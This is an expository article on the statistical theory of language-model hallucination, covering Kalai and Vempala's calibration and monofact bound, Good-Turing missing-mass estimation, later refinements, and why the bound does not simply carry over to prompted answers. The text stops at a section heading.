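# Can the statistical theory of language-model hallucination be extended from unprompted text to prompted answers?

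## Language models, prompts and the missing-mass estimate

A language model produces text by sampling from a probability distribution that training has fitted to a large collection of existing text. Some of what it produces is false but reads like a true statement, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024; first circulated in 2023) explains part of the problem statistically, giving a lower bound on how often certain models must state falsehoods when they generate text without a prompt. People usually ask language models questions, however, and extending the theory to the answers requires a separate mathematical argument.

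*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" as an example of a valid statement and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" as an example of an error. A model that produces the first sentence unprompted samples both the person and the date, but if a user asks for Mia Holdner's birthday, the person is already given and the model samples only the date.

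A theorem about unprompted text need not hold for prompted answers, because the error rate for unprompted text averages over the sentences a model generates, while the error rate for answers averages over the questions users ask. Suppose that 99 of every 100 birthday sentences a model generates unprompted correctly give Albert Einstein's birthday, and the other gives a wrong date for Mia Holdner. The error rate for these sentences is 1%. If half of users' questions are about Holdner and half are about Einstein, and the model gives the same dates when asked, then half of its answers are wrong. If all the questions are about Einstein, none of its answers are wrong. A model can also answer "I don't know", which rarely appears in unprompted text, so a theory of prompted answers has to specify how to count that reply.

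### One distribution, two uses

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. Write p̂(x) for the probability that the model assigns to the text x; over all possible texts these probabilities add up to 1. A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or other short strings of characters, and the probability of the sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₘ splits into one factor for each token:

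p̂(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = p̂(t₁) · p̂(t₂ | t₁) · … · p̂(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". This is ordinary probability theory, but Kalai and Vempala draw the practical consequence that any model able to generate whole texts can also predict the next token of an existing text, and vice versa. The equivalence ignores how much computation each task takes. For example, a writer could in principle produce a book word by word in a single pass, though writing one usually takes many drafts.

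A prompt is the text that a model receives and must respond to. With c for the prompt and r for the response, the same distribution yields the probability of a response given a prompt:

p̂(r | c) = p̂(c followed by r) / p̂(c)

Here p̂(c) is the total probability of all texts that begin with c. For example, if c is the question "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?", one in a million of the model's texts might begin with c, and three in a billion might consist of c followed by the answer "4/1". Dividing the second probability by the first gives a 0.003 probability that the model answers "4/1" when prompted with c, close to the 1/365 chance of a blind guess at the date.

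Dividing by the question's probability removes the effect of its rarity. One could alter the model so that it always or never answers this question with the right date, without changing the probability of any set of whole texts by more than one in a million. So even a very tight guarantee about the whole distribution can leave the answer to a particular prompt unconstrained.

Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, treat each text as a pair of question and response, so that the task of the model becomes to learn the probability of the response given the question. The pairs make the difference between the two settings easy to write down. Let e(c) be the probability that the model continues the opening c with something false, where c can be a question or the first words of a sentence, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is". Then

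- without a prompt, the error rate is the sum of p̂(c) · e(c) over all openings c;
- with prompts, it is the sum of μ(c) · e(c) over all prompts c.

The prompt distribution μ gives the probability with which users ask each question. Training a model does not force μ to equal p̂(c). Unprompted generation, which samples a whole text with nothing given, is the same as responding to an empty prompt. Kalai and colleagues treat it as the special case of their general setting in which μ puts all its probability on that prompt.

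### Hallucinations and the facts behind them

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement generated by a model. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, so trigram models, an older kind that predicted each word from the two before it, hardly hallucinated in this sense. Kalai and Vempala note that they produced mostly nonsense. Some authors instead count any statement that has no basis in the training data or the prompt, whether or not it is false. The theory largely avoids this dispute by assuming that the training data contain no errors, which means that a false statement has no basis in the data either.

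Kalai and colleagues report a typical case from May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates: "03-07" (the question asked for day and month), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

 Read with the day first, as asked, the earliest reply means 3 July, so none of the three dates comes near.

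A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that it cannot be inferred from patterns in the training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Nothing else in a corpus would reveal whether she did. They contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, which follow from a rule. The inequality 572 < 120523 may never have appeared in print, but anyone who has learned how to compare numbers can confirm it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, makes the same point with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label the photographs "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm, however advanced, can learn to label them with the pets' birthdays.

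A model can reproduce an arbitrary fact if the training data contain it, and Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom err on facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. Errors are a problem for facts that the data mention rarely or never, such as an obscure person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The boundary between arbitrary and systematic facts is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. If someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, the details of any one lunch are nearly systematic, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their assumptions may fail for facts with a mild pattern of this kind.

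### Base models and post-training

Developers build modern language models in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the texts in a large training corpus. In bits, a text to which the model gives probability 1/2 has a loss of 1, and a text to which it gives probability 1/1024 has a loss of 10. The result of pretraining is the base model. Post-training is all the later training, which turns the base model into an assistant. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model towards responses that human raters prefer.

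The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text and has no term for truth. After the words "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna", a good predictor gives high probability to "sandwich" and to "salad", which is useful for suggesting words on a phone keyboard. But text sampled from the same predictor will describe lunches that never took place. Kalai and Vempala analyze pretraining and warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it. A result about base models, even one that covers prompts, therefore does not automatically apply to the assistants people use.

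### Calibration

Calibration, the agreement between the probabilities that a model assigns and the frequencies in the true distribution, links good prediction to false statements. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explained the idea with a weather forecaster. He is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days to which he gave a 30% chance of rain, and the same agreement holds for every other percentage he announces.

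Calibration is a modest demand. A forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every day meets it, although his forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Calibration over all days also does not guarantee calibration over a selection of them. Dawid considers testing such a forecaster only on trials that follow a particular outcome. Suppose it rains on 30% of days overall, but on 60% of days after a wet day and about 17% of days after a dry one. The constant forecast of 30% is right on average, but much too low after wet days and much too high after dry ones. A prompt makes a similar selection by restricting attention to texts that begin with a given question.

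For a language model, the events are pieces of text or the facts they express. Kalai and Vempala prefer facts, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and because even the nonsensical trigram models were calibrated token by token. Roughly, a model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with probability z each have an average probability of z in real text. Suppose a model generates each of 1,000 birthday sentences with probability 1 in 10,000, and 900 of them are false and never occur in real text. The model is still calibrated on this group if the 100 true ones occur with an average probability of 1 in 1,000, since both distributions then give the group a total of 10%. A calibrated model can therefore generate many falsehoods, but it can also generate none, for example when it matches the true distribution perfectly.

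Base models are fairly well calibrated on at least some tests. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well and the match worsened after reinforcement learning. Such an exam measures confidence in a few given options rather than calibration over everything a model might generate. Each theorem in this field uses its own version of calibration, and the differences matter when the theory is extended to prompts.

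### Estimating what the data do not contain

The standard tool for estimating how often a model will meet facts missing from its training data is the Good-Turing estimator, which predates language models. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, trace it to the Second World War, when Alan Turing was working on the German navy's Enigma machine. Operators picked a three-letter sequence for the key from a book that listed all such sequences in random order, and they tended to open the book at the same places, such as where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to estimate the probability that the current sequence had already been used. I. J. Good, who had worked with him, published the analysis in 1953 with Turing's permission.

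The missing mass, which is to be estimated, is the probability that the next item drawn is one that hasn't appeared in the sample so far. In an overview of the same paper, Sridharan and Johnson imagine an urn with balls of an unknown number of colours. Someone draws ten balls, putting each back before the next draw, and records the following counts.

| Colour | Times drawn |
|---|---|
| Red | 4 |
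| Blue | 3 |
| Green | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 |
| White | 1 |

Observed frequencies would give red 40%, blue 30% and the other three colours 10% each, which leaves no probability for colours that have not yet appeared. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of those unseen colours, is the number of colours seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. Three colours appeared once in ten draws, so the estimate is 3/10, or 30%.

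We can use the colours already seen to estimate the total probability of the colours not yet seen. Suppose we set aside each of the ten balls in turn and check whether its colour occurs among the other nine. The green, yellow and white balls have no match, so three of the ten would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. We use that fraction to estimate the probability that the next ball will have a new colour.

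The algebra confirms this and shows why the estimate can be made without knowing how many items exist or how common each one is. An item with probability p stays unseen in n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all items. The same item appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this over all items and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate, the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, and the total difference is between 0 and 1/n whatever the probabilities are.

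Suppose the urn contains 35% red balls, 25% blue, 5% each of green, yellow and white, and 25 other colours at 1% each. After the ten draws in the table, the true missing mass is 25%, so the estimate of 30% is 5 percentage points too high. Averaged over all possible samples of ten from this urn, the missing mass is 33.5% and the estimate is 34.9%, a difference well within the limit of 1/10.

Even when the average difference is small, the error in a particular sample can be large, so the theory also needs a bound on that error. McAllester and Schapire gave the first such bounds, and Kalai and Vempala use a later form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate and the missing mass differ by at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n), again for every distribution. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 7.3/√n. For ten draws it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. For a million draws it is 0.7 of a percentage point,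 so if the estimate were 30%, the missing mass would be between 29.3% and 30.7% at that confidence level.

The error thus shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size n, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error of the Good-Turing estimate between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, or a typical error of about 0.78/√n. It also shows that any estimator has a worst-case expected squared error of at least 0.25/n, or a typical error of at least 0.5/√n.

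The missing-mass estimate needs a sample of independent draws and a next draw from the same distribution. Real training corpora meet the first requirement only loosely, since they contain duplicated documents. The second is natural for unprompted generation, because pretraining fits the model to the distribution that supplied the sample. But a user who asks about Mia Holdner is more like a person who looks into the urn and picks a colour on purpose, so the count of colours drawn once no longer estimates how often that person will pick a colour not yet drawn.

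An extension to prompts would have to give a lower bound on the rate of false answers to questions drawn from μ, using a quantity that can be counted in the training data. It would also have to treat "I don't know" as a response that is not an error, and replace calibration over whole texts with a condition on the model's responses to prompts.

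## The 2023 theorem for text generated without a prompt

The missing-mass estimate gives the probability that the next real document will state a fact absent from the training data. Kalai and Vempala use it to derive a lower bound on how often a model's output is false. They show that a calibrated model must make statements absent from its training data about as often as real text does, and that, under their assumptions about facts, nearly all of the model's statements of this kind are false.

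### Factoids, documents and random worlds

Kalai and Vempala call an arbitrary, plausible piece of information a factoid. Every factoid is either a fact or a hallucination. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" and "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/2" are different factoids, and at most one of them is a fact. Two wordings of the same claim count as one factoid. The theory does not cover systematic statements.

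The training data are n documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For a factoid y, write p(y) for the probability that a document from this distribution states y, and g(y) for the probability that a text sampled from the trained model does. The argument uses four sets of factoids:

- F, the facts;
- H, the hallucinations, meaning all factoids that are not facts;
- O, the factoids observed in the training data;
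- U, the unobserved factoids.

The hallucination rate is g(H), the total probability that the model gives to false factoids. The missing mass is p(U).

One of the theory's four assumptions is that each document contains at most one factoid. A document with none counts as stating an empty fact, which is true. Another assumption is that the training data contain no errors: every factoid that real documents state is a fact, and every fact has some chance of appearing in them. A factoid is therefore true exactly when it has some chance of appearing in real documents. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that in this framework a model trained on Wikipedia text hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. Kalai and Vempala note that one could define truth separately and get the same results, but with more notation.

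The third assumption, sparsity, is that falsehoods far outnumber facts. Formally, |F| ≤ e⁻ˢ|H| for some number s, where the bars denote the size of a set. Suppose a town has 1,000 dishes and 1,000 places to eat. Each person then has a million possible lunches on a given day and eats one of them, so e⁻ˢ is about one in a million. The exponential form suits facts with several parts, because each added detail multiplies the number of false combinations and leaves the number of true ones unchanged.

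Regularity is the fourth assumption and, by Kalai and Vempala's account, the most important. It concerns what the training data reveal about unseen factoids, so defining it requires a probability that an unseen factoid is true. Kalai and Vempala obtain one by drawing a world at random before any document exists. A world specifies which factoids are facts and how often real text states each one. The training data then rule out some worlds. A world distribution is regular if, for any training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be facts and have the same expected frequency in real text. For example, one could choose the facts at random from the set of factoids, rank them in random order, and make the frequency of each fact fall with its rank according to a power law. Some facts in such a world are very common and most are rare, but the training data don't indicate which unseen factoids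 are true.

Strict regularity fails for lunches. If the training data report what Alexa Wilkins ate last Tuesday, every other lunch for her on that day is false, while any lunch could still be true for someone the data never mention. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version of the theorem that allows an unseen factoid to be up to r times as likely to be true, and up to r times as frequent, as the average unseen factoid. If everyone eats one random lunch a day and real text reports all lunches equally often, r is roughly the total number of lunches divided by the number missing from the data, so it is about 2 when half are missing. People with predictable habits make r too large for the result to be useful, because a few unseen lunches are much more likely than the rest. A model could learn those habits and hallucinate less.

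### Calibration over pieces of information

Earlier work on the calibration of language models focused on tokens. Token-level calibration alone does not imply that a model hallucinates, and trigram models are a counterexample. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so a model can split its probability between "was born on 1 April" and "has her birthday on 1 April" without any uncertainty about the date.

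Kalai and Vempala define calibration on the distributions p and g over factoids instead. They coarsen p by sorting the factoids into bins and replacing each factoid's true probability with the average over its bin, so that every factoid in bin B gets p(B)/|B|. A model is calibrated if g equals some coarsening of p. The natural bins are the groups of factoids to which the model gives equal probability. The example below has four factoids, of which D is false.

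| Factoid | True probability p | Average over the bin | Model's probability g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| C | 20% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| D (false) | 0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

The model gives B, C and D the same probability, so they share a bin, and A has its own. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between g and the coarsened p, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of factoids. In the table it is 10 percentage points, the difference in A's probability. A model whose probabilities matched the third column would be perfectly calibrated, but a sixth of its texts would still contain the falsehood D.

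In a real model, few factoids may have exactly the same probability, so the general definition groups factoids of similar probability into bins that each receive about the same share of the model's output. The theorem holds for any number of bins, and also for bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale.

A model that generates all factoids with equal probability is calibrated too, because they all fall in one bin, even though it knows no facts. A model can therefore be calibrated in this sense without knowing the true distribution. Measuring calibration is much harder, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways to word each factoid. Kalai and Vempala concede that this may be intractable for real models and suggest testing the theory on synthetic data in which each fact has one standard description.

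### The bound

With sparse and regular facts, any learning algorithm produces, with at least 99% probability, a model for which

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · |F|/|H| − 7/√n

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents. It is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass.

Suppose half of a million training documents each state a fact that appears nowhere else in the data, so that the monofact rate is 0.5. Suppose also that miscalibration is 0.05 and that there is one fact for every million possible hallucinations. The bound is then

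0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.4427

so the model states a falsehood in at least 44% of its texts. The guarantee holds for any architecture and any training method, because the proof uses nothing about the algorithm except that it learns from these documents.

The inequality also sets a minimum miscalibration for any given hallucination rate. With the figures above, a model that never hallucinates must have a miscalibration of at least 0.49. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that only repeats random training documents makes no errors if the data contain none. This model is miscalibrated because it gives no probability to facts outside its training data, although real text would state them about half the time.

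The constants 300 and 7 come from the choice of 99% confidence. For any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

At δ = 0.01 the numerator of the last term is about 6.2, which Kalai and Vempala round up. This term is negligible for realistic data sizes, but the term before it depends on the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations, which does not shrink as the training data grow. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, call both terms negligible. For birthdays, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, the ratio term is 300 times 1/364, or 0.82. Even if every birthday appeared only once and the model were perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate would be at most 18%. At 90% confidence the ratio term falls to 0.08. The simple form of the bound is therefore strong for facts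 with many details, such as who ate what and where, and weak for facts with only a few hundred possible values.

The bound also applies to several types of facts at once, each with its own monofact rate. With ten types, the factor 300 becomes 3,000 and the 6.2 becomes 7.2, so the bound weakens only slightly for very sparse facts. Kalai and Vempala use this to compare posts about lunches with references to research articles. If half of all lunch posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. Few references occur exactly once, because even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on an institution's web page and in several indexes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect invented references, although language models were notorious for them. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such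 as a model too small to store so many references.

Kalai and Vempala argue that even a corpus covering much of the web can contain many facts only once. Developers remove duplicates from training data, and in power-law distributions a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once, however large the sample grows. For example, the minutes of a public meeting may record things that no other text mentions.

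 The theorem does not supply this fraction for any actual corpus; the figure of one half for lunch posts is an illustration.

### Why the bound holds

For example, a world might have a billion factoids, of which 1,000 equally common ones are facts. After 916 documents, about 600 of the facts would have appeared and 400 would not, so the missing mass would be 40%. About 367 facts would have appeared exactly once, and 367/916 is also 40%.

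The proof reverses the order of the random choices. In the theorem's setup, the world is drawn first and the training data are then drawn from it. Kalai and Vempala imagine drawing the training data first and then drawing the world from those still compatible with the data. The joint probabilities are the same, but training now finishes before the truth of any unseen factoid is settled, so the algorithm has no information beyond the training data about which unseen factoids will be true.

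Since the training data contain only facts, every hallucination is an unseen factoid. The hallucination rate is therefore the probability that the model gives to unseen factoids, less the part that falls on unseen facts:

g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U)

To bound g(U) from below, let q be the coarsened version of p. By the definition of total variation distance, g(U) is at least q(U) minus the miscalibration. The next step is to compare q(U) with the missing mass p(U). Averaging within a bin can move probability between seen and unseen factoids only if the bin contains both. If the unseen ones are in the majority and mostly false, as they usually are, averaging moves probability to them and makes hallucination more likely. But averaging can move probability to the seen facts when an unusually common unseen fact shares a bin with many of them. In an extreme case, a single unseen fact carries the whole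 missing mass of 40% and shares a bin with 600 seen facts. After averaging, it keeps only 1/601 of the bin's probability, so almost none of the missing mass remains in q(U).

Regularity rules this out on average. Kalai and Vempala show that the expected loss is at most the number of observed factoids times the largest expected probability of any unseen factoid. In the example, the 40% missing mass is, in expectation, spread over about a billion unseen factoids, so the expected loss is at most 600 × 0.4/10⁹, or 0.00000024. A perfectly calibrated model therefore places at least about 40% of its probability on unseen factoids.

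In expectation, only about 0.00004% of this probability falls on facts, because each unseen factoid has a chance of about 400 in a billion of being true. The expected share is the same whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen factoids or concentrates it on one.

The loss from averaging and the probability on unseen facts each have an expected value of at most e⁻ˢ, so together they reduce the bound by at most 2e⁻ˢ on average. If birthdays were perfectly regular, that would be 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The deduction is much larger at 99% confidence because it comes from Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Kalai and Vempala allow a failure probability of 2δ/3 for this step, which makes the deduction 3e⁻ˢ/δ, and leave δ/3 for the error of the Good-Turing estimate.

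### A model that meets the bound

A much higher general bound is impossible. To show this, Kalai and Vempala construct an algorithm that is nearly calibrated and never hallucinates more often than the monofact rate. It memorises the training data and counts the facts that appear only once. It then outputs an unseen factoid with probability equal to the monofact rate and an observed fact otherwise, choosing uniformly at random in each case.

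In the world with 1,000 facts, this algorithm gives each of the 600 observed facts a probability of 0.1% and each unseen factoid a probability of about 4 in 10 billion. It produces an unseen factoid 40% of the time, so its hallucination rate is at most 40%. Its miscalibration is at most the error of the Good-Turing estimate, which is very probably small for a large training set.

The construction is a poor language model because it ignores how common the observed facts are. It shows only that a calibrated model need not hallucinate at a rate above the monofact rate. A model that generates all factoids with equal probability is also calibrated, but it is almost always wrong, whatever the monofact rate.

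### Limits of the claim

The theorem relates hallucination to calibration, which post-training can reduce. Low pretraining loss alone does not force a model to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise samples from an ordinary language model. It hallucinates in fewer than 1% of its texts, and its loss on any document exceeds that of the ordinary model by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is a small difference for a long document. If the monofact rate is high, however, the theorem implies that the mixture is badly miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala leave open whether one can derive a bound from predictive accuracy alone.

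The bound also does not explain errors on facts that the data repeat. The preprint's abstract applies this to facts that tend to appear "more than once", and the published version by Kalai and Vempala changes the phrase to "repeatedly". The change is sensible because a model may still fail to learn a fact it has seen twice, even though this argument does not predict the error. The theorem also does not explain errors about a document that the user supplies, such as false claims in a summary, since one could filter them out by checking the output against the document.

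The minimum hallucination rate could also be lower for real text. Documents usually contain several related facts, and these facts can overlap. For example, if Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, she has been there at least once. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that such structure may make hallucination less likely than in their model. The usual argument that an idealised setting gives a conservative bound therefore holds for assuming error-free training data, because errors should increase hallucination, but it does not hold for every simplification in the model.

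### Hallucination without calibration

Das and Srivastava ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration, and look for the weakest condition that makes hallucination unavoidable. They separate two claims in the 2023 result. The existence claim is that a calibrated model must hallucinate with positive probability if the missing mass is large enough. The rate claim is that this probability is roughly the missing mass.

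Their condition is innovation, meaning that the model gives positive probability to statements outside its training data, or g(U) > 0. They call g(U) the innovation rate. Hallucination implies innovation, because the training data contain no false statements. For the converse, suppose the world contains at most K facts and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Any unseen statement the model can produce is then true with probability at most K/|U|, so a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. In the world with 1,000 facts and a billion factoids, this bound is 99.9999%. A perfectly calibrated model innovates whenever there is any missing mass, since it gives every fact some probability.

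This is more general than the 2023 theorem as a statement about existence, but it adds little for actual language models. Kalai and Vempala had already remarked that a model must hallucinate with positive probability if it gives every string positive probability, as language models commonly do. That probability might be negligible, so they set out to bound the rate.

Das and Srivastava's first rate bound is more informative. For any δ between K/|U| and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

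g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K/(δ|U|))

In the same example, at 99% confidence, hallucinations make up at least 99.99% of the innovation rate, which is the rate at which the model produces statements not in its training data. This bound uses only the half of the 2023 proof that does not need calibration. Calibration determines how often the model produces unseen statements, while sparsity and regularity determine how often those statements are wrong. A miscalibrated model can therefore lower its hallucination rate only by producing fewer unseen statements.

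A second bound is much lower but holds with higher confidence. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least g(U)/(K + 1). The proof has two cases. If the model gives no unseen statement a probability above g(U)/(K + 1), then the true ones, of which there are at most K, get at most K·g(U)/(K + 1) in total, which leaves at least g(U)/(K + 1) for false ones. If some unseen statement gets more than that, it is almost certainly false, and its probability alone exceeds the bound.

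These results matter most where the 2023 bound becomes vacuous, that is, where its lower limit on the hallucination rate is zero or negative. Kalai and Vempala's regularity has two parts: unseen factoids are equally likely to be facts, and they have equal expected frequency. With only the first part, their method gives an error term of K(n + 1)/(δ|U|), which grows with the training data. In the running example, the resulting bound is vacuous at 99% confidence from about 10,000 documents on, and at any confidence from about a million, or |U|/K. Das and Srivastava prove, without assuming equal expected frequency, that no amount of training data can eliminate hallucination as long as the model innovates.

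When both parts of regularity hold, the error term is 2K/(δ|U|), and the 2023 bound is vacuous only for δ below 2K/|U|. In the example, this happens only at confidence levels above 99.9998%.

Das and Srivastava also translate their results back into missing mass. Without the assumption of equal expected frequency, averaging within bins can remove most of the missing mass, as in the case of one common unseen fact among many seen ones. They show that a share of at least 1/(K + 1) always survives. With probability at least 1 − δ,

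g(H) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1) − 1/(δ|U|) − miscalibration

With 1,000 facts and a missing mass of 40%, this bound is about 0.0004 minus the miscalibration, so a miscalibration of 0.04 percentage points wipes out the guarantee. With both parts of regularity, the 2023 theorem gives nearly the full 40%. Das and Srivastava's version for confidence 1 − K/|U| divides the missing mass by (K + 1)² and is weaker still. They fairly describe their first result as a qualitative recovery of the 2023 theorem. It shows that missing mass and hallucination are still linked under the weaker assumptions, but the link it establishes would be too weak to detect in practice.

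They tested the innovation rate on small n-gram models, which predict each word from a few preceding ones, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each generated text made sense as a review, not whether it was true. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share absent from the training data. However, a garbled sentence would count as a hallucination in this test but not if hallucination is defined as a plausible falsehood, so the result is weak evidence about factual errors.

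These proofs all assume that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement much more plausible than another. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that this would make scientific discovery by a language model practically impossible, because sparsity and regularity together cap the expected probability of stating an unseen truth at about e⁻ˢ. They add a set of candidate statements, the frontier, each true with probability between α and β given the training data. If β is one half, a model will on average make at most one discovery for every falsehood it produces on the frontier. A model that places 40% of its probability on unseen statements, all on the frontier, would then have an expected hallucination rate of at least 20%, compared with almost 40% under full regularity. The monofact rate still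 measures how much unseen material a calibrated model produces, but the share that is false now depends on how much can be inferred about the candidates from the training data.

None of these theorems covers varying prompts. Das and Srivastava fix the prompt as the empty string and refer to the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues for the prompted case. They say, without proof, that their conclusions would at least remain valid in more realistic settings. Uzunoglu and colleagues also state their theorems for unprompted generation, but they test them by giving a model a set of chemical elements and some target properties and asking it to name the material. They found that models recovered more materials absent from the training data when more of the element combinations in that data occurred only once. Because the elements are part of the prompt, this measure is based on how often a kind of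 question appears in the training data, whereas the monofact rate in the theorem is based on how often whole statements appear.

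## Why the 2023 argument does not carry over to prompts

Kalai and Vempala discuss prompts in a short appendix to the 2023 paper, where they make two observations but prove no theorem. A model need not hallucinate on some prompts, but on others it can hallucinate far more often than in unprompted text. Therefore, no useful lower bound on the hallucination rate computed from the training data alone can hold for every choice of prompts.

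### One model under different prompts

Suppose a town has 1,000 people and each document states the birthday of one of them, chosen at random. A training set of 916 documents then contains about 600 of the birthdays. A model generates every name equally often, followed by the right date for those 600 people and a random date for the other 400. This model is perfectly calibrated in the 2023 sense because it gives each of the 600 known birthdays its true frequency of 0.1% and spreads the remaining 40% of its probability evenly over the 146,000 possible name-date pairs for the other people, who are also the subject of 40% of real texts. Without a prompt, it states a false birthday in 40% × 364/365, or 39.9%, of its texts.

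The same model's error rate changes with the prompts. In every row except the first, each prompt is an opening such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is".

| Prompts | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Complete sentences, including the date | 0% |
| Names of the 600 people in the data | 0% |
| Names of all 1,000 people, equally often | 39.9% |
| Names of the 400 people missing from the data | 99.7% |
| Names of people who do not exist, if the model still gives a date | 100% |

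The monofact rate is about 40% in every row, because the training data are the same.

The first row is Kalai and Vempala's extreme case of a harmless prompt. The prompt is a complete document, so the correct completion is empty, and a model that adds nothing matches real text perfectly without stating anything false. The same holds whenever the prompts contain the facts and the completions do not. This depends on counting only errors in the completion, because Kalai and Vempala draw the complete documents from the model's own distribution, and in this example about 40% of the prompts would contain a false birthday.

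For their second observation, Kalai and Vempala suppose that users ask only the prompt with the highest error rate, so the average over prompts is the error rate of that one prompt. In the fourth row, if nothing in the data favours any date, a guessed date is right one time in 365, so the error rate is 364/365 however the model chooses its guesses. Their own example is "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true completion.

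They also suggest that hallucination may be even more likely when prompts come from a different distribution than the training data. The table shows that it can also be less likely, for example when users ask only about people the training data covers.

The 2023 theorem does carry over to one kind of prompt distribution. If the prompts are openings that leave the factual claim to the completion, and they occur as often as the model itself would generate them, the prompted and unprompted error rates are equal. For other frequencies, the error rate of each opening still lies between 0 and 1, so

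prompted error rate ≥ unprompted error rate − total variation distance between μ and the model's distribution over openings

For prompts that name only the 600 people in the data, the distance is 40 percentage points and the inequality guarantees nothing. It is useful only if users ask about people roughly as often as documents mention them.

### Prompts with no true answer

The elves prompt presupposes something that does not exist. It can still be completed truthfully. Kalai and Vempala give the example "actually never mind, I have no idea", but they consider such a completion unlikely if the training data contain no similar retractions. Their pessimism applies mainly to base models, since post-training can teach a model to reject the false premise.

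In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how often models answer questions about made-up terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones into more than 60,000 plausible new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that never occur in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens. Six small post-trained models gave an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what such a term or name meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. These figures may overstate the problem, because the test counts every answer as a hallucination. For example, a model would fail if it explained the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, although this is the natural reading.

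Models also differ widely on the same prompts in other tests, so a false premise does not determine the error rate by itself. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, compared with 26.4% for a Gemma model and 12.7% for a Llama model. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from all vendors accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025, but Anthropic's Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time towards the end of that year.

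Such prompts also occur outside artificial tests. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, rest on a false presupposition. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), models answered 500 of these questions as fluently as 500 sound ones. When asked directly whether the premises were sound, one of the better models had an average score of 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), models adopted an unsupported premise when they could use it to reach an answer, but not when it was equally coherent but useless.

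A theorem about prompts has to specify which responses to questions with false premises are correct. If no response is correct and a quarter of all questions have false premises, every model has an error rate of at least 25%, whatever its training data. If rejecting the premise is correct, the minimum error rate on these questions is zero.

### Errors against a supplied text

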